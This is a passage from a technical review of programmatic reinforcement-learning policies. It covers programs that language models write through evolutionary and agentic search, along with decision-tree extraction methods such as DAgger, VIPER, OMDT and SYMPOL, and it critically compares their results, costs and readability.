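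Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should test programs on tasks that require something networks struggle to learn. They propose, as an example, a sparse maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works and a robot that senses only nearby cells has to remember where it has been. They trained on 20 × 20 mazes and tested on 100 × 100. A recurrent network, which has an internal memory, scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. To find a program, they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite Python code and keeps the best-scoring versions. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that visits all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This program scored 1.00 on both sizes.

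This comparison is weaker than it looks. The printed program reads the complete map of walls and the exact position of the goal, and plans the whole route before the robot moves, whereas the agent in the problem the paper introduces senses only the cells around it. The paper criticises earlier work for the same kind of uncontrolled difference. The program's score also comes from a single run. The experiment shows that program search can find an exact algorithm that works on a map of any size, but not that a network with the same map would have failed.

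These tests support the claim that programs transfer better when a task calls for a loop or an exact algorithm, but not the general claim that a policy transfers better because it is a program. A program can state the loop or algorithm once and apply it at any size, and the parking results suggest that networks rarely learn the equivalent. The evidence for this narrower claim is two state machines out of 30 and one maze program. In racing and Karel, the benefit came largely from slow driving and few inputs, and networks with those advantages transferred about as well.

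Another practical advantage of programs is that the search can select their inputs. NDPS cut 29 sensors down to two by itself because it searches short programs first, whereas Rajabpour and colleagues had to choose the network's inputs and reward, guided by earlier successful programs. Readers can also notice before the first test if a program leaves out something important. For example, they can see that the Aalborg programs contain nothing about the road ahead, and can expect trouble on a track with sharper bends.

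## Policies written as code by language models

The searches described so far have no built-in knowledge of programming, so they need a small language to limit the number of programs they could try. A large language model, such as GPT or Claude, has been trained on a vast amount of human code. It can usually write a plausible policy in Python on the first attempt, and it can revise a policy that fails.

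### How the loop works

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic, write policies for six Atari video games. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model receives a list of the allowed actions and a description of the observations, here the position, size and velocity of each object on the screen. It writes a Python function that turns an observation into an action.
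2. The function plays one episode without any help from the model.
3. The model receives its own code, the score and a record of the play, and writes a revised function.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 20 episodes, and the system keeps a copy of the best program so far.

In Pong, where a paddle moves up and down to return a ball, one program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The record showed the paddle arriving late. The model then aimed for the ball's height five time steps ahead, and the next episode scored +18 out of a possible 21. Shortened, the new program reads:

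```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if   paddle.y < target - 4: move down
elif paddle.y > target + 4: move up
else: stay
```

Here y is the vertical position on the screen, increasing downwards, and dy is its change per time step. The model needed seven attempts and about 25,000 steps of play to get this far.

Many revisions make the program worse. In 72 percent of the 360 Atari episodes, the program scored below the best earlier program in the same run, so the system has to keep that earlier program.

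Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 100,000 steps of training, PPO scored lower than the programs on all six games. After 20 million steps, it scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lower on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs' scores come from the best single episode of each run, so they overstate the method's typical performance, which varies greatly from one revision to the next.

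### What changes when the language is Python

A language model can write a policy without anyone designing a grammar or a sketch. Engineers had to build PID controllers into the racing-car sketch, but a language model has already learned about them in training. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the states, actions and reward function of 19 environments, but not the transition probabilities. For robot arms, the model wrote proportional controllers, which use only the first of the three PID terms. For random grid worlds, it wrote standard planning methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths.

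These programs matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning algorithm in 15 of the 19 environments, including a simulation of insulin dosing. In 11 environments, they needed less than a tenth as many interaction steps. Some of the ties are probably cases where both approaches failed, since neither solved two of the five grid worlds. The programs did worse on simulated robots whose policy must set the torque at every joint.

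A model's training data can include the test itself. In one maze task, Gemini reproduced the layout from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with their own. They also invented the random grid worlds so that these could not have been in the training data.

The disadvantage of Python is that it doesn't limit a program's form. A grammar can restrict every policy to, say, a short if-then-else over known sensors, but a Python policy can be a long list of special cases, a planner or even a neural network. People who want something simpler have to ask the language model for it and check the result.

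### Evolving a population of programs

Repeatedly revising one program can stop producing improvements, so many systems keep a population of programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a population of ten programs for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently on a pad. In each generation, they scored every program on ten landings, selected the better ones and asked GPT-4o to modify or combine them.

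The results depended heavily on what the model was told. With about 45 model calls, the prompts of FunSearch, the method behind the maze program described earlier, led to an average reward of 9. These prompts show programs in order from worse to better. Prompts that added episode statistics, types of failure and hints about the task led to 67. Guo and colleagues then extended the richer version to 200 calls and about a million simulation steps, the same number of steps as PPO:

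| Policy | Average reward | Episodes scoring at least 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 144 | 70% |
| PPO | 214 | 60% |

If the percentages come from the ten evaluation episodes that the paper describes, the program's lead is a single landing.

The evolved program divides the descent into three altitude bands. It fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than 1.0 in the highest band, 0.5 in the middle one and 0.2 near the ground. An engineer who finds the last limit too high can change that one number.

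### Feedback from pictures

A low score in Lunar Lander does not show whether the craft tipped over or ran out of time. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MLES, a method that turns each program's behaviour into an image, for example by overlaying frames from the episode, and gives it to a model that can interpret images. The researchers tested MLES with GPT-4o-mini on Lunar Lander and on Car Racing, where the policy receives only an image of the track. They used the same evolutionary search without images as a control and set the same limit on training episodes for every method.

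| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Same search, no images | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |

A Lunar Lander score above 1 means a successful landing every time, and a Car Racing score of 100 means completing every track. The images made a large difference in Car Racing and a small one in Lunar Lander. MLES and PPO performed about equally overall, although MLES's score dropped more than PPO's from the five training landings to the ten test landings.

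The choice of model also mattered. Without a starting program, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.67 on Lunar Lander, while the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01. Poor results from 2024 and 2025 may therefore be due more to the models of the time than to the approach.

When one model call both interprets an image and rewrites the code, nobody can tell which step caused a bad revision. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) therefore uses one call to write a diagnosis from the image and another to repair the code using that diagnosis. It also stores snippets of code to reuse in later repairs. REFLEX solved Acrobot, Pendulum and Lunar Lander after a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls, compared with 41, 53 and 49 for MLES using the same model. Without the image diagnosis, REFLEX needed 28, 46 and 43. All three methods had similar scores on Lunar Lander after 100 calls, so the benefit on that task was mainly that REFLEX needed fewer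 calls to solve it.

### Programs that compete with each other

In a game with opponents, a policy that beats its latest rival may lose to an older one. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of past policies for a wrestling game in which the aim is to push the opponent's ball out of a ring. A new program enters the pool only when it wins more than 60 percent of its matches against opponents already there. Until then, a language model analyses its matches, lists its weaknesses and rewrites it.

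The system ranks the pool by Elo rating, as in chess. The expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a player rated 400 points higher should score about 0.91. The system adjusts the ratings after each match and chooses stronger policies more often as opponents.

Newer policies in the pool had higher ratings. After 20 rounds, the latest one won all its matches against a random policy and three programs that language models had written with simpler prompts. It was also the longest program of the five. Lv and colleagues did not compare it with deep reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how it would do against a neural network trained by self-play.

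### Why constants need a search of their own

A language model can infer from experience that a controller should push harder when a pendulum is further from upright, but it has no good way to determine whether the multiplier should be 9.4 or 6. It writes numbers as text, and each guess requires a model call. A program with the right structure may score badly because of one wrong constant, and the search may discard it.

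Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, let the model choose the structure and a numerical optimizer choose the constants. Their system replaces every number in a new program with a placeholder. The optimizer then changes the values at random, runs the program in simulation and keeps the change if the return improves. It does this 100 times per program, while the model is writing the next batch. They ran the search with and without tuning for the same length of time:

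| Task | Reward without tuning | Reward with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged runner | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot dog | 34 | 153 |

The maximum is 1,000. Tuning helped most on the robots with many joints. The model was small by current standards, with seven billion parameters, and the experiments included no deep reinforcement learning.

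Ahmed and colleagues use a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give it even less numerical work. For simulated robots, it writes only a list of quantities that might matter, such as the body's height, its forward speed and a sine wave that sets a rhythm. A random search then finds how strongly each quantity should affect each joint. The resulting two-legged runner covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps and had a return of 3,959. It far outperformed programs that plan with a learned model, but they did not train PPO on these tasks. A high return also did not always mean good walking. Their humanoid earned 473 points, mostly for staying upright, and finished 0.44 metres behind its starting line.

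Separate constants also make a policy easier to adapt. In the game Flappy Bird, where a bird must flap through gaps between pipes, the programs still worked without changes when gravity was stronger or the gaps were narrower. They failed in other altered versions, but refitting the constants often fixed them without calling the language model again. Refitting could not fix a program when gravity pointed upwards, because that requires a different rule.

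### Coding agents and held-out tests

The most extensive comparison with deep reinforcement learning under equal conditions comes from fluid dynamics. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run experiments and read the results for hours at a time. The 13 tasks included using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Each agent had as many simulation steps as the neural networks it was compared with.

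The best programs beat the best of three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the best network. GPT-5.5 averaged a normalised score of 1.13 on the seven smaller tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (0.98), Claude Opus 4.7 (0.88) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.50). The GPT-5.5 agent cost about 12 dollars per task.

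Programs that score well during the search can do worse on new episodes. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) ran ten searches on each of six tasks with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then tested the final programs on 100 new episodes. On Lunar Lander, six of the ten final programs averaged above the target of 200. None reached the target on a two-legged walker or in Car Racing. On Acrobot, six of the ten searches ended with a program that scored at least as high in the search as the first generation's winner but did worse on new episodes. Each search scored its programs on the same ten episodes, so the programs may have become too specialised to those episodes.

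Some evidence also comes from outside simulation. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, 2026) evolved a program for a robot arm in a simulator and then ran it on a physical arm.

### Who chooses the action

All these systems use the language model only during development. The finished policy is a fixed program that people can inspect before anyone uses it. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses the model to help develop a compiler, which then turns each new goal into a policy program without the model.

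A language model can also act as the policy itself and choose every action, which makes it a very large neural policy. It may write out reasons for an action, but these aren't a rule that someone could check in advance. It is also slow. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a model acting directly took 1.29 seconds per action, compared with 11 millionths of a second for the program. The model scored −17 on Pong.

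Some fixed programs are nearly as hard to predict. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used a GPT-5.4 coding agent to write a policy for a simulated four-legged robot. At every step, the program tests dozens of short action sequences in a physics simulator and starts the best one. A reader can understand this procedure but can't work out its choices by hand. The policy scored over 6,000, in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning.

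### Is the code readable?

Most of these programs are short. Guo and colleagues' lander program has 59 lines, and Bosio and colleagues' programs have fewer than 35. But Weng argues that line count is a poor measure of complexity, since 80 lines that all affect one another can be harder to maintain than 500 well-organised ones. His agent's program for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, improved from 387 points to the maximum of 864 through a series of patches. One shifts the paddle when the ball is stuck in a loop, another handles fast, low balls, and others apply only after the score passes 432. Each patch makes sense on its own, but a reader has to work out how they interact.

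Some programs contain branches that have no effect. Ahmed and colleagues print a Flappy Bird program that appears to account for the bird's falling speed in three places. In each, the program does not flap if the bird is falling fast, but the next line gives the same result if it isn't. Almost the whole program reduces to flapping when the bird drops below a height that depends on the distance to the next pipe.

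Names and comments can be wrong too. In the ball-in-cup program that Bosio and colleagues print, two conditions test whether a distance is greater than a negative number, which is always true. The program also treats three inputs as the ball's position, although the ball moves in a plane and has only two coordinates. In their program for a two-legged runner, the variable "vel" holds three positions and no velocities, according to the program's own description of its inputs. A reader who trusted the name would misunderstand how the robot keeps its balance. Such errors don't affect the score, so the search doesn't select against them.

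A short program can also be hard to interpret if its behavior depends on learned numbers. One of Garnier and colleagues' controllers is six lines long, but one of its constants is a learned list of weights for all the sensor readings. Their program for mixing a fluid, by contrast, ignores the sensors and alternates between two actions every four steps. It is easy to understand, and a reader can see that it will not react if something goes wrong.

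Hardly anyone has measured whether people understand such code. Guo and colleagues count lines of code instead. Hu, Tong and colleagues showed their programs to 20 graduate students with a computer science background, who reported that they could understand them. The students found the comments particularly helpful, although a language model had written those too. They did not have to predict an action or find a mistake.

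## Learning a policy as a decision tree

A decision tree is a program that consists entirely of nested if-then-else tests. It has no loops and no memory, so it can express less than many of the programs described so far, but fast standard algorithms can learn it from examples. An invented tree for the intensive-care problem might look like this:

```
Is blood pressure below 65?
  yes: Is heart rate above 110?
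         yes: large dose
         no:  small dose
  no:  no drug
```

A nurse starts at the top, answers each question and follows the matching branch until it ends in an action. A patient with a pressure of 60 and a heart rate of 95 gets the small dose. Each question is a node, as is each ending, called a leaf. This tree has two questions and three leaves, so it has five nodes. Its depth is two because its longest path has two questions. A tree of yes-no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions.

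The usual algorithm for building a decision tree starts from a list of states, each labelled with the right action. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes how it picks the question that best separates the actions, splits the list by the answer, and repeats this on each part until every state in a part has the same action. The Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², is a common measure of how mixed the actions in a part are. Here pₖ is the share of states in that part labelled with action k. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mix of two actions and 0 when there is only one action.

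This procedure is greedy because it chooses each question without considering later ones. Suppose the large dose is right when exactly one of two measurements is high. Neither question separates the doses by itself, so a greedy algorithm assigns no value to either question, although the two answers together determine the right dose.

### Why copying the oracle's own episodes fails

Reinforcement-learning problems don't include the correct action for each state, but a trained neural network, called the oracle, can supply one. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, records the states the oracle visits and the actions it takes, then fits a decision tree, called the student, to that record.

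*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how one mistake can take the student to states that are missing from the record, where it may keep making mistakes until the end of the episode. Suppose an episode has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the student disagrees with the oracle in a share ε of the states that the oracle visits. The student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can affect up to T steps, so the expected extra loss can be as high as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that is 100, the loss of an episode in which every step goes wrong.

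The same happened in their experiments, where the students were simple linear controllers rather than trees. In a kart-racing game, a student that copied a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from. The driver's laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student that ended up right against one often stayed stuck.

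Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), from which NDPS and PROPEL took their input augmentation, collects the missing states:

1. The oracle plays, and the student learns from the record.
2. The student plays. For each state it reaches, the oracle supplies the action that it would have taken.
3. DAgger adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection.
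4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and DAgger keeps the student that performs best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

DAgger's guarantee is

J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + uTε + a constant

where J is the expected total cost and ε is now the error rate of the best available student on the states that the students visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. If the oracle can always recover at a cost of 2, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to about 2. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as when a balanced pole falls over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

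### VIPER and the states that matter most

DAgger counts all disagreements equally, even though some are harmless and others are disastrous. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the oracle's Q-function to tell them apart. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

V\*(s) − min Q\*(s, a)

where V\*(s) is the expected return when the oracle acts, and the minimum is the expected return if someone takes the worst action once and the oracle then continues. Suppose two actions in a routine state have Q-values of 10 and 9.5. The weight is 0.5, because even the worse action loses little. In a critical state with Q-values of 10 and 0, the weight is 10. VIPER therefore samples the critical state 20 times as often, and the tree has a much stronger incentive to get it right.

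VIPER works as follows:

1. The oracle plays a batch of episodes. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. The oracle labels every state reached, and VIPER adds the labelled states to its collection.
3. VIPER draws a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight.
4. CART, a widely used greedy algorithm, fits a tree to this training set.
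5. After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

Some oracles have only action probabilities and no Q-function. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value.

The weights are based on V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is the return the student loses by choosing a in state s. Added up over the states the student visits, these losses equal the difference in return between student and oracle. Q-DAgger, the general algorithm from which VIPER derives, therefore guarantees J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + Tε plus a small remainder, where ε is the weighted error. The factor u is absent because the weights already include how much return each mistake loses. In tasks with critical states, if the student is accurate in those states, this bound grows in proportion to T, while DAgger's grows with T² however well the student handles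 them.

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor. In episodes of 30 steps, the oracle walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of 30. The student has only two possible policies, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" disagrees with the oracle only at the turn, but earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees almost everywhere but earns, say, 29.5 at the other end. "Always left" is therefore the better policy when disagreements are counted, but "always right" is better when the losses are added up.

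VIPER's weight is cruder than the exact loss because it assumes the student will choose the worst action. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10 even if the student only confuses the first two. In the corridor, an impossible move ends the episode, so every state where the choice matters has the same weight, and VIPER would still favour "always left". The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it applies to Q-DAgger but not to VIPER's trees.

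The trees nevertheless performed well:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed 127 nodes to reach a score of 20 on Pong, and DAgger needed 3,459. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769 and DAgger 7,967.

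Later experiments did not reproduce this advantage. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of a given size played Pong about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that their result may differ from the earlier one because of their richer tests, how they limited tree size, or oracles with poorly estimated Q-values. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also found little difference between VIPER and a simpler form of DAgger when the trees were small. The evidence for relabelling the student's own states is therefore stronger than the evidence for weighting them.

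VIPER trains one tree at a time, which causes problems when several agents must coordinate. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows a team's trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what each teammate's finished tree will do. With trees at most six questions deep, these teams coordinated better in three simulated environments than teams with trees trained separately.

### Large enough to match, too large to read

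The perfect Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree has almost 4,900 questions. No person will read that many leaves, but a computer can go through every one. This is what Bastani and colleagues wanted, and they proved safety properties of their toy Pong and cart-pole trees.

Some of a tree's size comes from copying the oracle's arbitrary choices between equally good actions, which takes extra questions but doesn't improve the policy. In a fruit-picking example from *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), the policy computed by Storm, a tool for solving known MDPs, needed a tree 15 layers deep. The researchers found a short tree only after they added questions about which fruit had the most left and searched for any good policy with a short tree, instead of copying Storm's. Within a minute, the search found the policy of picking whichever fruit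 has the most left.

Limiting the size of a copied tree does not ensure a good policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows this with a game in which an agent must cross a slippery 12 × 12 frozen lake without falling into holes. The oracle often travels through the right side of the lake. VIPER, limited to eight leaves, uses some of them to copy the oracle there, although its own tree never reaches that side. It has too few left to avoid the holes on the left. This is the same distillation gap that PROPEL was designed to reduce.

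### Computing the best small tree

Vos and Verwer's alternative, OMDT, finds the tree of a given depth with the highest expected return in a known MDP, without using an oracle. It does this by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The main variables x(s, a) measure how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The program maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the expected reward, under three kinds of constraint:

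- The agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, given the transition probabilities.
- Variables that can only be 0 or 1 choose one question for each node and one action for each leaf.
- x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree assigns action a to state s.

A standard solver then searches for the best tree and computes an upper limit on how well any tree of that depth can perform. If the best tree found reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that depth is better.

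Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth three, which have at most seven questions, on 13 small MDPs. In this selection of their results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| "Exactly one is high" (XOR) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
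| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT's trees came close to the best possible policy in eight of the 13 tasks. They beat VIPER's in eight, tied in three and lost in two. OMDT took less than a minute to solve the XOR task, which has the pattern that defeats greedy algorithms. In a navigation task, OMDT's tree performed as well with seven questions as a tool that copies the optimal policy exactly did with 68.

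OMDT requires every transition probability, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Within two hours, it proved its tree optimal in seven of the 13 tasks but found no good tree for tic-tac-toe. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that is orders of magnitude faster and can also shrink an existing tree. In an MDP with 1.5 million states, it made the given tree 90 percent smaller while losing 1 percent of the optimal performance. The search still requires a complete model, which a hospital or school doesn't have.

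### Turning questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the problem so that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm produces a tree. It hides the measurements from the agent but lets the agent query them.

Suppose blood pressure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At the start of each decision, the agent's only information is that the pressure lies between 0 and 1. It can take a normal action, such as giving a dose, or check whether the pressure is above 0.5. If it isn't, the range shrinks to 0–0.5, and the agent can check again or give a dose. The agent receives a small penalty for each check, which discourages unnecessary ones. After a dose, the range resets to 0–1.

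Because the agent acts only on the ranges, two patients with the same answers always get the same dose. The policy is therefore equivalent to a tree, even if a neural network represents it. The tree can be extracted by giving the network the starting ranges and recording its choice. If the choice is a question, the same step is repeated with the ranges that result from each of the two answers. Once every branch ends in an action, the tree reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. A second network, which estimates returns during training, can use the real measurements because the finished policy doesn't use that network.

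Topin and colleagues tested three versions of this method. In a production task with seven items, their trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER, and earned almost the same reward. In a driving task with potholes, where the maximum score is 50, their best version scored 49.2 and VIPER 46.3, with trees of similar depth. The method did particularly well when they limited the depth. If the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, the agent learned to stay in a lane that had no potholes but gave slightly less reward. VIPER's trees hit the potholes because they were trained to imitate an oracle that steered around them.

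These are toy problems. The largest production task had ten yes-no measurements, and the driving task had one. Marton and colleagues write that the method scales poorly because the new problem is harder than the original. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to the agent having to act without seeing the full state. It shows how to remove this obstacle when the underlying task is ordinary classification, but not for sequential decisions in general.

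### Training a tree with gradients

Gradient methods scale better, but they need a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore uses soft trees. Each question in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the measurements and sends the state down both branches, for example 70 percent to the left and 30 percent to the right. The action is a blend of all the leaves. After training, the method converts the soft tree into an ordinary one by keeping one measurement per question and making each answer yes or no.

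The conversion can ruin the policy, as it did for the blended programs of π-PRL. In Marton and colleagues' tests, a soft tree scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole before conversion and 128 after. Vos and Verwer left these trees out of their comparison because they did no better than random.

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training, so whenever the tree chooses an action, every question tests one measurement and has a yes-or-no answer. To compute the gradient, the algorithm ignores the rounding step that makes the answers hard and treats them as smooth. This makes the gradient approximate, but the tree that collects the rewards is the same one that people later read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs no changes, so the tree can replace the policy network directly.

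| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |

SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, compared with 291.6 for the copied trees of depth eight. A million steps of training took less than 30 seconds. Neither SYMPOL nor the other trees reached 200 on Lunar Lander, the score that counts as success. Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because a change to the top question can send most states down different paths. SYMPOL reduces this problem by using more experience for each update as training proceeds.

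Marton and colleagues read one of the trees and found a fault that its score did not show. The agent had to walk around lava to a goal that was always in the same corner, and it succeeded every time. But the tree only made it follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck, as did neural policies. After they retrained it with random positions, the agent recognised the goal and walked to it.

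### Questions that compare two measurements

A decision tree that tests one measurement at a time needs many tests to compare two measurements. To find out whether the ball in Pong is above the paddle, it has to test whether the ball is above 10 and the paddle below 10, then whether the ball is above 20 and the paddle below 20, and so on. An oblique tree can combine several measurements in one test, so it only has to check whether ball height minus paddle height is greater than 0.

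Kohler and colleagues' system, INTERPRETER, uses DAgger or Q-DAgger with CART but adds the difference between every pair of measurements to the list of possible questions. This list can become very long, so INTERPRETER first removes measurements that never change. In the game Seaquest, this reduces 172 measurements (14,706 pairs) to 54 (1,431 pairs). INTERPRETER then prints the finished tree as Python code.

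With 16 nodes, the trees matched or beat their oracles on simple control tasks and on three Atari games, including Pong. With 64 nodes, they did so on six of eight Atari games. Single-measurement trees scored far below the oracles on these games. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the oracle for the half-cheetah and a swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper, two robots that have to keep their balance.

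Short trees are also easy to edit. In Seaquest, the instructions tell the player to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies, so the learned policy rarely brought a diver to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up when it is carrying a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

Differences are easy to interpret when both measurements have the same unit, but sometimes the units differ. In a simulation of maize farming, INTERPRETER copied an expert's rule that applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. Its tree gave the right amount every time, but the first test in the tree is whether the nitrogen reading minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, which a farmer would find much less clear than the expert's schedule.

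### Pruning a large tree

Another approach is to prune a large tree that already works. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distil a network into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, run it, and count how often it visits each node. Their algorithm removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the tree again. It accepts the edit only if the return stays above a minimum, a condition they call a non-inferiority test. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the policy. The record of accepted edits shows how each one affected the return.

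The minimum return for the next tree is

min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ )

where R is the return of the last accepted tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scored 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, so Γ is 190. If the last accepted tree scored 185, the next must score at least 175. If it scored 165, the floor applies and the next must score at least 160. Without the floor, a long series of small losses could add up to a large one.

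On CartPole, one step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its performance. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average return from 236.5 to 206.4, compared with 262 for the network. The return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. The tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8, and the one with 31 leaves scored 168.2.

Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the standard deviation of the 32-leaf tree's return was 91. Non-inferiority tests in medicine account for such uncertainty, but this algorithm only compares averages, so it can accept a harmful edit after a lucky set of episodes. Pruning also can't restore what the first tree failed to learn. On the half-cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 before any pruning, while the network scored 8,898.

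Ringer and Tokic note that a node the policy seldom visits may still be vital. The test on the return is meant to protect such nodes, but it can only do so if the situations they handle come up during the test. A branch for a drug reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would be among the first candidates for removal, and a test on a few hundred simulated patients would probably show no loss without it.

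## How readability is measured and what it costs in performance

Most of the experiments so far judged readability by size, counting nodes, leaves or lines of code. Ringer and Tokic prune their trees because an explicit policy can still be too large for people to understand. But size alone isn't enough to tell whether people can use a policy, or how a tree compares with a small neural network. Researchers have therefore tested people, had language models explain programs, and measured how long computers take to run policies.

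### Asking people to work out the action

Researchers usually test readability by giving people a policy and a situation and asking what the policy will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test with 15 participants. Each received a tree, a list of if-then rules and a neural network for CartPole. They worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the policy was.

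Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and took significantly less time with them, even though the researchers had simplified the network by rounding its weights to two values and removing the nonlinear steps between its layers. When participants later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The paper reports ratings and times, but not how often people found the right action.

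*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) also checked participants' answers. Its policies are trees with a short formula at each leaf. In Lunar Lander, for example, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. Thirty-four people calculated the acceleration and lane change that a policy would choose for a simulated car. They did this three times each for a tree, the same tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network.

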